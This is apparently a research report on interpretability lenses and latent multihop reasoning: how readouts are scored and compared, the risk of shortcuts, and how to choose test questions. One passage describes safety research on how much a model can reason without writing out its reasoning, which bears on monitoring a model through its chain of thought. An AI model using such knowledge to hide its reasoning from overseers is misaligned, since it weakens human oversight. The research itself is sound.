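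Any-layer scoring also requires knowing the target, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out, because it picks the target's best rank over all layers. An auditor studying an unfamiliar prompt doesn't know the target, and so can't tell which of sixty lists to believe. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also report hit rates for separate bands of layers. Wang and Reid supplement the any-layer score with one restricted to the middle half of the network.

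Ni and Zou use a stricter score. They choose a band of layers before the experiment and average the hits over it, so one lucky layer contributes little. They then subtract the hit rate for a control concept, which removes much of the score that is due to chance. They set *k* to 100, which is 0.08 percent of the smallest vocabulary in their study and 0.04 percent of the largest, so the test is twice as strict for the model with the largest vocabulary.

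### Several right words, or a word in several pieces

A lens may show a correct intermediate as any of several tokens. In the item about the opposite of "petit", "large" is as correct as "big". Many tokenizers also have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial with a lens for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, includes a French prompt asking for the season after summer. The tutorial's summary puts "summer" near rank 2 in the middle layers, but the token with a leading space never ranks better than 12th. At *k* = 10, the item therefore passes or fails depending on which tokens the experimenter accepts.

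The sensible solution is to accept all of these forms and take the best rank among them. The experimenter should write the list before seeing any readouts and use the same list for every lens, because each extra form raises the chance rate.

Each hidden step should count as one intermediate, even if its concept has several names. The paper's pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered, so a prompt with two steps has twice the weight of a prompt with one.

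It isn't always clear which steps a prompt requires. Wang and Reid give the example "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", with Seattle as the intermediate step and Canada as the answer. But a model may have stored the fact that the Space Needle is in Washington. It could then go from the Space Needle to Washington to Canada without representing Seattle, and a lens that correctly showed "Washington" would fail the test. An answer key should include every route the item's author can think of.

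Words that span several tokens cause a different problem. Nanda notes that many models use a separate token for each digit, so a lens has no single entry for 22 written in digits, even if the model has a direction for that number. Tokenizers differ, so an intermediate that is one token for Sonnet 4.5 may be two for an open model. Reusing the six sets on another model therefore requires checking them again with that model's tokenizer.

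Wang and Reid score only the forms that are single tokens in the model under test, and report how much of each set these forms cover. This avoids ambiguous matches but may leave out less common words. Ni and Zou need names of people, places and institutions, so they look for the first token of each substantial word in a name. They skip generic words such as "University" and remove any token that two concepts in the same item share. This makes more names testable, but many words can share a first token. If a tokenizer splits "Marseille" into "Mar" and "seille", for example, a hit on "Mar" could come from a representation of a marathon. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead extends the lens to concepts of several tokens.

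### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues found that, on Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens had the largest area on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multihop and association, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both lenses and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry.

In those two sets, the next token at the readout position is a period or a new line, so the tuned lens fills its lists with punctuation and whitespace. This choice of position makes the two sets especially hard for the tuned lens, but the tuned lens also came last on the other four sets, where the next token carries more information.

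The comparison with the logit lens may understate the J-lens's advantage. Nanda observes that an intermediate probably stays in the residual stream after the model has computed it, so the logit lens can still find it in late layers, where that lens works well. If the J-lens shows "Mars" from layer 20 and the logit lens only from layer 40, both can get a full score when a hit at any layer counts, although only the J-lens showed when the concept first became readable.

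Comparing ranks layer by layer avoids this. In *The Jacobian lens*, the J-lens gave the intermediate a better rank than the simpler logit lens did in 16 percent of cases in the early layers, rising to a peak of about 60 percent at layer 17 of 24.

Nanda also points to variants of the J-lens that measure only the effect on the current position. These variants are only slightly better than the logit lens on these sets, so most of the J-lens's measured gain comes from including later positions. This is unsurprising for poetry, since the intermediate is a word that the model will write later.

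### Why agreement with the next token is the wrong test

Checking a lens against the model's own next-token prediction is much easier because it works on any text, but it can rank lenses differently from a test on hidden intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues measured agreement with the model's output in several ways, including the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The tuned lens agreed best with the output at every depth. The J-lens agreed worst, and through most of the network it was further from the output than even the logit lens. On the test of intermediate steps, the J-lens came first and the tuned lens last.

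The tuned lens wins the next-token comparison because that is what its training optimises. A readout that ignored the activation and returned the model's final output at every layer would have a KL divergence of zero. But its top word on the planet prompt would always be "red", which would give no information about what the model had computed by layer 20. A readout that correctly put "Mars" first at layer 20 would score worse, because it would disagree with the final output.

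A low score for agreement with the model's output is not a good sign in itself, though, because a lens with a transposed matrix would also score low. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's last place as a strength, but this is convincing only because it also recovers the intermediate steps.

Outside implementers have nevertheless used next-token agreement as their main measure, including in *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis on LessWrong, also found that the J-lens for GPT-2-medium agreed less well with the next token than the logit lens did. The post treats this as a fault and tries to correct it by adding a multiple of the identity matrix, λ*I*, to *J*. Agreement rose steadily with λ. But the final normalisation removes overall scale, so as λ grows the modified lens approaches the logit lens, which already had the better score. At layer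 12 the mixture scored higher than the logit lens (0.294 to 0.275), so *J* contributed something. The post concludes that users must regularise the matrix this way, at least on small models. That advice makes sense for predicting the next token, but the post doesn't test whether the change makes intermediates easier or harder to find.

The two abilities are related. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured both on all six sets with Qwen3-8B. Their next-token score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, that rank the true next token first. Their intermediate score is the number of layer-position pairs at which an intermediate is in the top ten. They then rebuilt the J-lens without the derivatives that link a position to itself, which should make it worse at reading the immediate next token.

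On multihop prompts, the next-token score fell by 30 percent, from 1.65 to 1.15, while the intermediate score hardly moved (16.58 before, 16.75 after). But on order of operations, the intermediate score halved, from 12.82 to 6.24. Averaged over the six sets, both scores fell, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are more closely linked than they had expected. Next-token agreement may therefore be a rough warning sign, but on multihop questions it can change a lot without any loss of the intermediates, so it can't replace a direct test.

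### Who chose the questions

Anthropic invented the J-lens, wrote the prompts and chose the measure on which the J-lens performed best. This may have favoured the J-lens even if everyone acted in good faith, because people who develop a method learn which cases it works on and tend to write more of them. Gurnee and colleagues also compared several recipes for the J-lens on the same prompt sets, where the default recipe had a small advantage, so the evaluation was not entirely independent of the method's development.

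The choice of recipe can't explain much of the result, because the recipes scored similarly. The choice of prompts is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, the prompts are synthetic and Anthropic wrote them. Anthropic has released them with its code under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them, so outsiders can look for faulty items and run the sets on other models with their own code.

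*The Jacobian lens* reports such a run on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its developer fitted the lens on 100 prompts and left the final layer out of the scoring.

| Set | J-lens area | Logit lens area |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens again beats the logit lens on all six sets, so its lead doesn't depend on Anthropic's models. But the margins differ. On Sonnet 4.5, the lead was modest on multihop and substantial on poetry, whereas here the J-lens has twice the logit lens's area on multihop and almost the same area on poetry. The association and poetry scores are so low that they provide little evidence about either lens. The run also had no tuned lens, so it doesn't test that part of the paper's comparison.

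Other studies have found methods that beat the J-lens on this kind of test, which would be unlikely if the prompts just favoured the J-lens. Wang and Reid's lens for the recurrent state of Mamba-2 outscored the ordinary J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. On order of operations, its area was 0.795, against 0.460 for the ordinary J-lens. Its poetry score was only 0.101, and about half of that remained when they scrambled the coordinates of the state. The state lens is also made of averaged derivatives, so its success could reflect the same bias towards derivative-based methods.

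De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a text-writing model that beat the J-lens at decoding the kind of intermediate content that Gurnee and colleagues study. They also tested the J-lens on 334 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark built by other researchers. They made a direction for each concept from example texts, then asked a language model to pick the concept from ten candidates using a summary of the lens's top ten words. The language model picked correctly for 85.3 percent of the concepts with the J-lens, 95.8 percent with their own method, and 61.4 percent with a search for matching text in a large corpus. The J-lens can therefore name concepts that Anthropic didn't choose. But the researchers constructed these directions, so the test doesn't show that the lens finds steps in a model's own reasoning. The study also isn't fully independent, because one of its advisers co-wrote the J-lens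 paper.

Rerunning the released prompts can expose errors in the original measurements, but testing whether the results depend on the choice of questions requires new ones. Whoever writes the new questions should fix the accepted words, the readout positions and the range of *k* before running any lens, and should check that the model can answer them. For example, on the French prompt about the season after summer, Qwen3.5-0.8B gave the correct answer, "automne", a probability of 2 percent and "année" (year) 67 percent.

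## What models can recall across several facts without writing out reasoning

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers. A multihop question, such as "What color is the fourth planet from the sun?", is a fair test of a readout only if the model answers it in the first pass after the prompt. If the model first writes "The fourth planet is Mars", a lens applied to later tokens may only be picking up "Mars" from the text. If the model can't reach "red" without writing that sentence, the first pass may not contain the intermediate concept "Mars" at all.

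Researchers call immediate answering no-CoT because the model writes no chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) first. Most of them study it for safety reasons, because people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning need to know how much a model can work out without writing anything. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, argue that if models couldn't combine even two facts without writing out their reasoning, they might also have to write out the complex reasoning that serious harm would require.

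### Why the order of the lookups matters

In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the subject is the song "Imagine", the intermediate entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. In the usual account, early layers retrieve Lennon at the token "Imagine", attention carries the result to the last token, "is", and later layers retrieve Ono there.

A forward pass visits each layer once, so the lookups have to happen in the right order. If the model stores Lennon's marriage around layer 10 but identifies Lennon only at layer 20, it identifies him too late to look up the marriage. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a model spread its facts evenly over its layers, any two would be in the right order half the time. If order were the only problem, accuracy would be about 50 percent, or higher if the model stored some facts in several places.

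### Two studies from 2024

The first large studies tested models that are now old, but later work still builds on the studies' designs. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on a dataset called TwoHopFact. It has 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of relations, such as the mother of a song's singer.

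To test the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or "the singer" to "a plagiarist". The original wording gave Wonder the higher score in about 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. To test the second hop, they altered the activation to raise Wonder's score. This moved the model's prediction closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60 percent of cases.

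Both effects occurred together about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, but two unrelated effects with rates of 70 and 60 percent would coincide 42 percent of the time. The 40 percent figure is therefore not evidence that a prompt with the first hop is more likely to have the second. The measure also counts any increase, however small, so it is a poor guide to how often the model gets the answer right.

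Success depended heavily on which kinds of fact were combined. For up to 23 percent of these combinations, Yang and colleagues found evidence of the two-hop route in more than 80 percent of prompts. Larger models did better on the first hop but hardly improved on the second between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, then looked for the layers where each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata and tested six models with Patchscopes, which has a model put an activation into words. When the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the intermediate entity at the subject's last token in 46 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the answer at the prompt's last token in 71 to 86 percent. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at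 layer 13.5.

The researchers also collected questions where a model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. Patchscopes still found the intermediate answer at the subject in 41 to 78 percent of these failures. A lens's output of "Lennon" can therefore be correct even when the model gets the question wrong.

If models fail because the intermediate appears too late, it should appear later for wrong answers than for right ones. In Llama 3 8B it did, at layer 11.9 for wrong answers and 8.9 for right ones. But in two of the six models, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

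Back-patching is a more direct test. Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the pass continue from there, so the model could use those layers again. This corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The result supports the late-arrival account, but the percentages are upper limits. The researchers counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some corrections may be luck.

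Layer 9 of 32 is in the first third of the network, where the J-lens returned mostly noise on Sonnet 4.5. Biran and colleagues report that in early layers the logit lens's top tokens often did not include the intermediate, even though Patchscopes could decode it. A lens that returns single tokens may therefore find the intermediate only some layers after the model has retrieved it.

### Longer chains

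Models may not work through longer questions one hop at a time. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark with questions of two to four hops. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 followed the expected order, with the intermediate answer appearing at the subject at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at the last token at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6.

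Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a long question can trigger the answer by association, before the model has worked through the steps. They tested this by corrupting activations and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early activations at the last few tokens lowered it more than corrupting them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the subject mattered much more.

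Patchscopes produces noisy output from early layers, although Llama 3's four-hop result remained after the researchers applied their filters. Patchscopes also runs the activation through a language model, which might complete part of the chain itself and make an answer seem available earlier than it was.

The counts in the same study show how often a model combines facts it knows, because the table includes only multi-hop questions for which the model answered each single-hop question correctly.

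| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

If Llama 3 combined each additional fact as reliably as the first two, its score of 59 percent on two-hop questions would fall to 35 percent for three hops and 21 percent for four. It scored 41 percent on both, which suggests that some of the longer questions can be answered in an easier way. Selection may also contribute, because chains in which the model knows all four facts are probably about well-known subjects. In either case, a lens's failure to show an intermediate answer on a four-hop question is weak evidence against the lens, so two-hop questions are a safer test.

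### Facts that never appeared together

Tests with real facts can't fully settle whether a model combines them, because its training data may already contain the combined answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained models on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that requires both facts (a two-hop question), to encourage the models to learn to combine facts. They tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

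Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy stayed at chance. To test whether this was because the facts were stored in the wrong order across layers, the researchers trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. The model still failed, so storage order can't be the whole explanation.

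In another attempt, researchers rewarded Llama 3 for representing the intermediate answer at layer 10 in a form that the logit lens could read. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy didn't improve.

The same models did better in easier conditions. Llama 3 answered some two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning when both facts were in the same training document, or in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. It also succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language.

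Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama 3 recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored about 64 percent, so it combined them in roughly three out of ten of those cases. This is strong evidence that the model composes facts, because no training document could link a fictional person to Scala's creator.

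Balesni and colleagues speculate that models struggle because they learn the intermediate answer as an output but have to use it as an input. A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce "Hay", but to answer the two-hop question, it has to use the same representation to look up the next fact. *Feature Resemblance* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a related conclusion in a simplified setting, where two-hop reasoning emerges only if the training data include examples that map the intermediate to itself. Such examples would connect the output and input forms. Neither explanation accounts for why models succeed when only one of the facts is invented, a result that Balesni and colleagues found surprising.

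The J-lens measures how strongly an activation pushes the model towards saying a word. If the speculation is right, the lens could show "Lennon" clearly when Lennon is in a form suited to output, even if later layers can't use that form to find his spouse. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that upper layers often fail to use an intermediate answer that the model has retrieved correctly.

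### Shortcuts and how to detect them

A model may answer correctly without forming the intermediate. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" occur together in many documents, so a model could connect them without going through Lennon. Biran and colleagues tested for this by deleting the relation between the subject and the intermediate from the prompt. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it can answer without using the fact that Lennon performed the song, so they excluded the question for that model.

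A model may also guess the answer from the rest of the question. To detect guesses, Biran and colleagues deleted the subject and asked for "The spouse of the performer". This report's running example could easily fail such a test, because people so often call Mars the red planet that "The color of the planet is" may be enough to produce "red". Questions with few likely answers are especially easy to guess. If a question asks for the last letter of a chemical element's name, "m" is correct for about 70 percent of the elements.

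The two deletions removed 10 to 14 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. Each model needs its own filter because each has learned different associations. The filter checks only the model's top prediction. If the model ranks "Yoko Ono" second for "The spouse of Imagine is", the question stays in the set, although the association could still help the model answer it.

To check whether the model has memorised the answer to the complete question, which deleting words doesn't reveal, a researcher can search the training data for documents that contain both the subject and the answer. This is possible only when the data are public, and a search may miss paraphrases and translations. Balesni and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yang and others as evidence that memorised answers explain much of the success without chain of thought on real facts, but not all of it. They add that filtering documents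 on the scale of a training corpus is too difficult to allow firm conclusions. Using invented facts avoids the problem, but the researcher first has to train the model on them.

Another check is to ask the single-hop questions separately. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a correct answer to a multihop question when the model gets at least one of its single-hop questions wrong. If a model can't name the performer of "Imagine" but still answers "Yoko Ono" when asked for the performer's spouse, it probably didn't recall Lennon as an intermediate step. The check is imperfect because a model can recall a fact under one wording but not another.

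Some answers are so closely related to the intermediate that a lens can show the intermediate even when the model reached the answer without using it. For the question "What is the main language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?", the intermediate is France and the answer is French. A lens that shows "France" may be picking up a word related to the upcoming answer. One way to check is to run the lens on a prompt that leads to "French" without asking about a country. If "France" ranks just as high there, its appearance in the original test is weak evidence of an intermediate step. A simpler option is to choose questions whose intermediate and answer are less closely related, such as Mars and red.

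Passing all of these checks doesn't establish that the intermediate determined the answer. According to Balesni and colleagues, an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku found two-hop circuits alongside shortcuts. A lens can therefore correctly show an intermediate that only partly determined the answer. Measuring the intermediate's contribution requires an intervention such as a swap.

### Making the model answer immediately

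The simplest way to prevent written reasoning is to tell the model to answer directly, with no other text before or after, as Balesni and colleagues did. A model may not follow this instruction, so experimenters often add few-shot examples, which are sample questions followed by bare answers. They can also prefill the model's reply by writing its first words. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave ten examples and prefilled the reply with "Answer:". They also turned off the reasoning setting on models they accessed through an online service.

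Reasoning models are trained to think at length before answering, so testing them without written reasoning takes an additional step. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, started the reply of one such model, Kimi K2.5, with an empty thinking block, so the model continued as if it had finished thinking.

These controls are weaker on closed models. The services for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow users to prefill a reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may distort those results. They also couldn't control how each provider ran its models. These problems matter more for comparing companies' models than for testing a readout, which requires access to the activations. Someone who runs the model locally can inspect every token it generates.

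Even with open models, the output needs checking. Baherwani and colleagues found that some additions to the prompt made Qwen3.5-397B give long answers instead of short ones, which reduced its accuracy to almost zero. A program that scores only the final answer would record the drop as a lack of knowledge.

Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, counting sequences or lists of animals, are the same for every question, so they contain no information about the answer. They give the model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. Brauer and colleagues found that filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to 72 percent on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler before the question had no such effect. Accuracy rose with the amount of filler up to a point and then declined.

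Filler also changes where the intermediates appear. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the logit lens found the first number in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer. Without filler, the two numbers were only weakly readable, even though the sum was clear on questions the model answered correctly. A lens applied only at the last token could therefore miss intermediates that were easy to read a few positions earlier. A J-lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 found all three values most often at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, and the two lenses' accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points.

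Filler can help even when the model can't use it to work on the question. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-235B, the benefit persisted when they prevented the filler from attending to anything before it. They suggest that filler may sometimes help by changing how the model distributes its attention.

Repeating the question can also raise scores, a finding Baherwani and colleagues attribute to Ryan Greenblatt, who measured how recent models perform without chain of thought. Tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole question, which most tokens in the first copy can't. For a readout test, repetition adds another set of positions where the intermediate might appear.

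Few-shot examples can change whether filler helps a model. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that most helped Qwen3-235B without examples hurt it when the prompt included ten examples, and vice versa. Two studies that use different numbers of examples may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. Examples can also affect the readout. If one of them mentions Mars, the lens may show "Mars" on the next question because of that mention. The examples should share no subjects, intermediates or answers with the test questions, and the experimenter should measure accuracy with the same prompt used for the lens readout.

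### What models could do by July 2026

The best estimates for models of about 8 billion parameters come from Llama 3 8B. It scored 59 percent on real facts it had learned, though shortcuts may have helped, and about 20 percent when an invented fact ruled shortcuts out. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer models of this size may do better.

There is less evidence on medium-sized models. After filtering out shortcuts, Biran and colleagues had 656 correct answers from Llama 3 70B to study. This number isn't an accuracy rate, because they took at most 100 questions for each type of intermediate answer.

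Brauer and colleagues tested several much larger open models. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has a trillion, although each uses fewer than 40 billion per token. The table gives no-CoT accuracy without filler, then with filler.

| Model | Sum of two recalled numbers | Letter in the name of a recalled city or element |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 21% → 24% | 61% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 27% → 36% | 69% → 75% |
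| Kimi K2.5 | 39% → 48% | not reported |
| Qwen 3 480B | no gain from filler | 43% → 47% |

In both kinds of question, the model has to add two numbers or spell a name after recalling the facts, so a wrong answer doesn't mean that it failed to retrieve them. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong with filler in the prompt, the logit lens still found both numbers but not the total. The letter scores may also include some lucky guesses.

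Few public measurements of multihop recall exist for frontier models. Brauer and colleagues report that Greenblatt measured Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions at 18 percent, and at 34 percent with 300 counting tokens as filler. Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models did better on two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning, although the gap seemed to narrow as models grew.

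Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic, where the prompt supplies all the numbers, so the model doesn't need to recall facts. On problems with five to seven nested operations, GPT-5.2 scored 23 percent without filler, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62 to 92 percent with filler, by far the largest gain in the study. Users can't prefill replies from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so their scores are less certain than those of the open models.

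Models that did well on one task didn't always do well on the other. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 99 percent of the time but solved only 19 percent of the nested problems. An experimenter therefore needs to measure a model's accuracy on the questions that will test the lens, rather than choose questions based on general claims about what it can do without writing out its reasoning.

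## Fitting the difficulty of the test to the model

A set of questions can be too hard or too easy to test a lens. If the model can't do the task, both good and bad lenses score near zero (a floor effect). If the task is very easy, every lens may score near the maximum (a ceiling effect), or the model may reach the answer without a separate intermediate step. The same problem occurs outside interpretability. Braintrust (2026), a vendor of evaluation software, describes a test whose first version was so hard that every score was zero, and whose second was so easy that every score was 100 percent.

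### Too hard: a model with 0.8 billion parameters

The association and poetry scores for Qwen3.5-0.8B show a floor effect. The J-lens had areas of 0.053 on association and 0.039 on poetry, compared with 0.003 and 0.031 for the logit lens. *The Jacobian lens* counts both tasks as wins for the J-lens, but warns that neither lens reads much on tasks this hard for such a small model.

A lens would score 0.053 if it ranked the intermediate first on about one prompt in twenty and scored zero on the rest. In a set of 50 prompts, one prompt can add at most 0.02 to the score. The J-lens's lead on poetry is 0.008, so replacing one prompt could reverse the result.

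The model's size may explain these scores, but a lens that missed content the model did have would score just as badly. Telling the two apart requires a separate test of the model's ability. This is awkward for the association and poetry sets because the next token is a period or a new line, which doesn't show whether the model can do the task. The experimenter can instead ask the model which feeling or idea an association passage conveys, and for poetry, let it write the second line and check whether it rhymes. The *R-lens* post filtered its questions by whether each model answered correctly, but only in the multihop and multilingual sets.

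A model that passes such a check may still not represent the concept when nobody asks for it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage set in the past. When they asked for the next word, the model gave one that fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. It did appear when they asked when the events took place. A model might be able to name the grief in a passage when asked, but not represent "grief" in a form the method can read while it processes the passage, so passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for a fair test.

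### Too easy: the Qwen 3.6 27B replication

The replication by Nanda, Blank and Bhatia had the opposite problem. They fitted their J-lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and used WikiText for some experiments. They measured derivatives at the penultimate layer and skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, whose activations were unusually large.

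The quantitative tests used new questions adapted to what Qwen could do, though little time was spent improving the data. The tests measured reading by the harmonic mean of the intermediate's rank, which is 1 divided by the mean reciprocal rank, and swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. They compared the J-lens vector for the English intermediate with the J-lens vectors for its Chinese translation and for the answer, and with the logit lens.

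Several of Anthropic's findings appeared in Qwen in weaker form. Swapping concepts had a small positive effect on what the model reported. Telling the model to think about something while it did another task worked moderately well. Comparing the geometry of different layers showed bands like those in Sonnet 4.5, but less distinct. The team also fitted a lens to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, using four prompts. It seemed to do reasonably well, but they didn't check it closely.

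On the six kinds of prompt, the results in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* were mixed:

| Set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, for reading and for swaps |
| Typo | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, but the team counts it as replicated |
| Multihop | Seemed weak but effective, until they compared it with swapping the answer |
| Poetry | Failed |
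| Arithmetic | Failed |

Each association question accepted only one word. For a passage about someone who can't buy groceries without strangers pointing and holding up their phones, the accepted word might be "fame", and a lens that showed "celebrity" would get no credit. When the team read individual examples, relevant words ranked much higher than others. They also couldn't explain the results as an effect on the predicted next token. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on people judging relevance after seeing the lists. A rerun that accepted more words would be stronger evidence.

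On multihop, swapping the intermediate changed the answer somewhat, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda's interpretation is that the questions Qwen could answer weren't hard enough, and that they contained pairs such as France and Paris. Consider "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The vector for Paris may be roughly the vector for France plus a general "capital city" direction *c*, and the same may be true of Japan and Tokyo:

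$$v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{France}} + c, \qquad v_{\text{Tokyo}} \approx v_{\text{Japan}} + c$$

Subtracting one from the other removes *c*:

$$v_{\text{Tokyo}} - v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{Japan}} - v_{\text{France}}$$

Changing France to Japan then pushes the activation in the same direction as changing Paris to Tokyo. This swap can produce "Tokyo" even if the model never used the country as an intermediate step. The model might have computed in parallel that the subject was French and that the answer should be a capital, and added the two.

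Nanda considered the same explanation for Anthropic's own multihop result but thought it unlikely there, because in Sonnet 4.5 swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer (median over successful trials). If the intermediate swap had worked only by changing the answer, both swaps should have started working at the same depth.

This account of Qwen is still an interpretation. It predicts that the intermediate swap would do better on questions without such pairs, which a new set of questions could test. A noisy lens could instead explain the result, since Nanda expects errors in the vectors to harm swaps more than readouts. But the small number of fitting prompts is probably not the cause, because Anthropic's lens worked almost as well with ten prompts as with a thousand.

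Questions about the color of a planet or the number of legs on an animal make a better test than questions about capitals, because no single direction turns planets into their colors. Choosing more obscure facts does little to make the test hard enough. The capital of a small country would be harder for Qwen to name, but a single direction could still turn the country into its capital.

### Choosing the questions

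An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by testing the model on the candidate questions before running any lens. The first step is to test each fact separately, with prompts like "The fourth planet from the Sun is" and "The color of Mars is". *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) scores models on each sub-question with the correct previous answer already filled in, and then on the whole question. Filling in "Mars" prevents a mistake about the planet from also counting as a mistake about the color. If the model gets one of the facts wrong, the question can't test whether a lens finds the intermediate answer.

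The experimenter then asks the combined question and allows no written reasoning. One attempt isn't enough, but repeating the identical prompt adds less than it seems to, because the forward pass before the first answer token is the same each time and only the random choice of token differs. If the answer is a single token, the experimenter can read its probability directly. Changing the wording or the example questions is more useful because it also changes the activations. Accuracy can depend heavily on such details. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 17 to 31 percent after a change to the prompt. For models that might reason anyway, any response containing reasoning counts as wrong in the post, which is a good rule here too.

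The scoring program needs checking at this stage, because a fault in it can make the model look weak. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a library that estimates a model's confidence from the probability of "True" at a certain position. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the most likely token there for Qwen3-8B was always a bare letter. In 289 cases it was the letter of the correct answer to the quoted question, so the model was often answering that question correctly while the library measured the probability of "True".

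The experimenter then uses the deletions described in the previous section to find and remove questions that the model can guess or answer through a shortcut, and also removes pairs like France and Paris. The remaining questions should vary in difficulty. If the model gets every question right every time, the set may consist mostly of famous facts whose combined answers it has memorised. With a mixture, the experimenter can also check whether the intermediate ranks higher on questions the model answers more reliably.

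After that, the set and the scoring rules should stay fixed. Otherwise it is easy to find a reason to discard a question on which the lens did badly. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tested models trained on artificial worlds of objects, people and locations. It selected cases using only the inputs, taking the first 16 permitted pairs of each type from each of eight groups. Selection for a multihop test can't be this strict because it has to use the model's answers, but it can still be done without using the readouts.

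Building a lens involves choices, such as which layers to search and how many early tokens to skip, and the experimenter will prefer whatever scores best. Half of the questions can guide these choices, and the other half should be held back and used only once, at the end. All questions about Mars, for example, should be in the same half. Otherwise, settings that happened to suit Mars would raise the scores on both halves.

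### Ten candidates

The table applies this procedure to ten questions, using invented pass rates. Each rate is the number of correct answers out of ten wordings. "Guess" is the higher of two rates, one measured after deleting the subject and the other after deleting the link to the intermediate. The procedure keeps a question if the model gets at least 9 on each fact, at least 3 on the combined question and at most 2 on "Guess", and if the answer isn't closely related to the intermediate.

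| Question | Intermediate | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Combined | Guess | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
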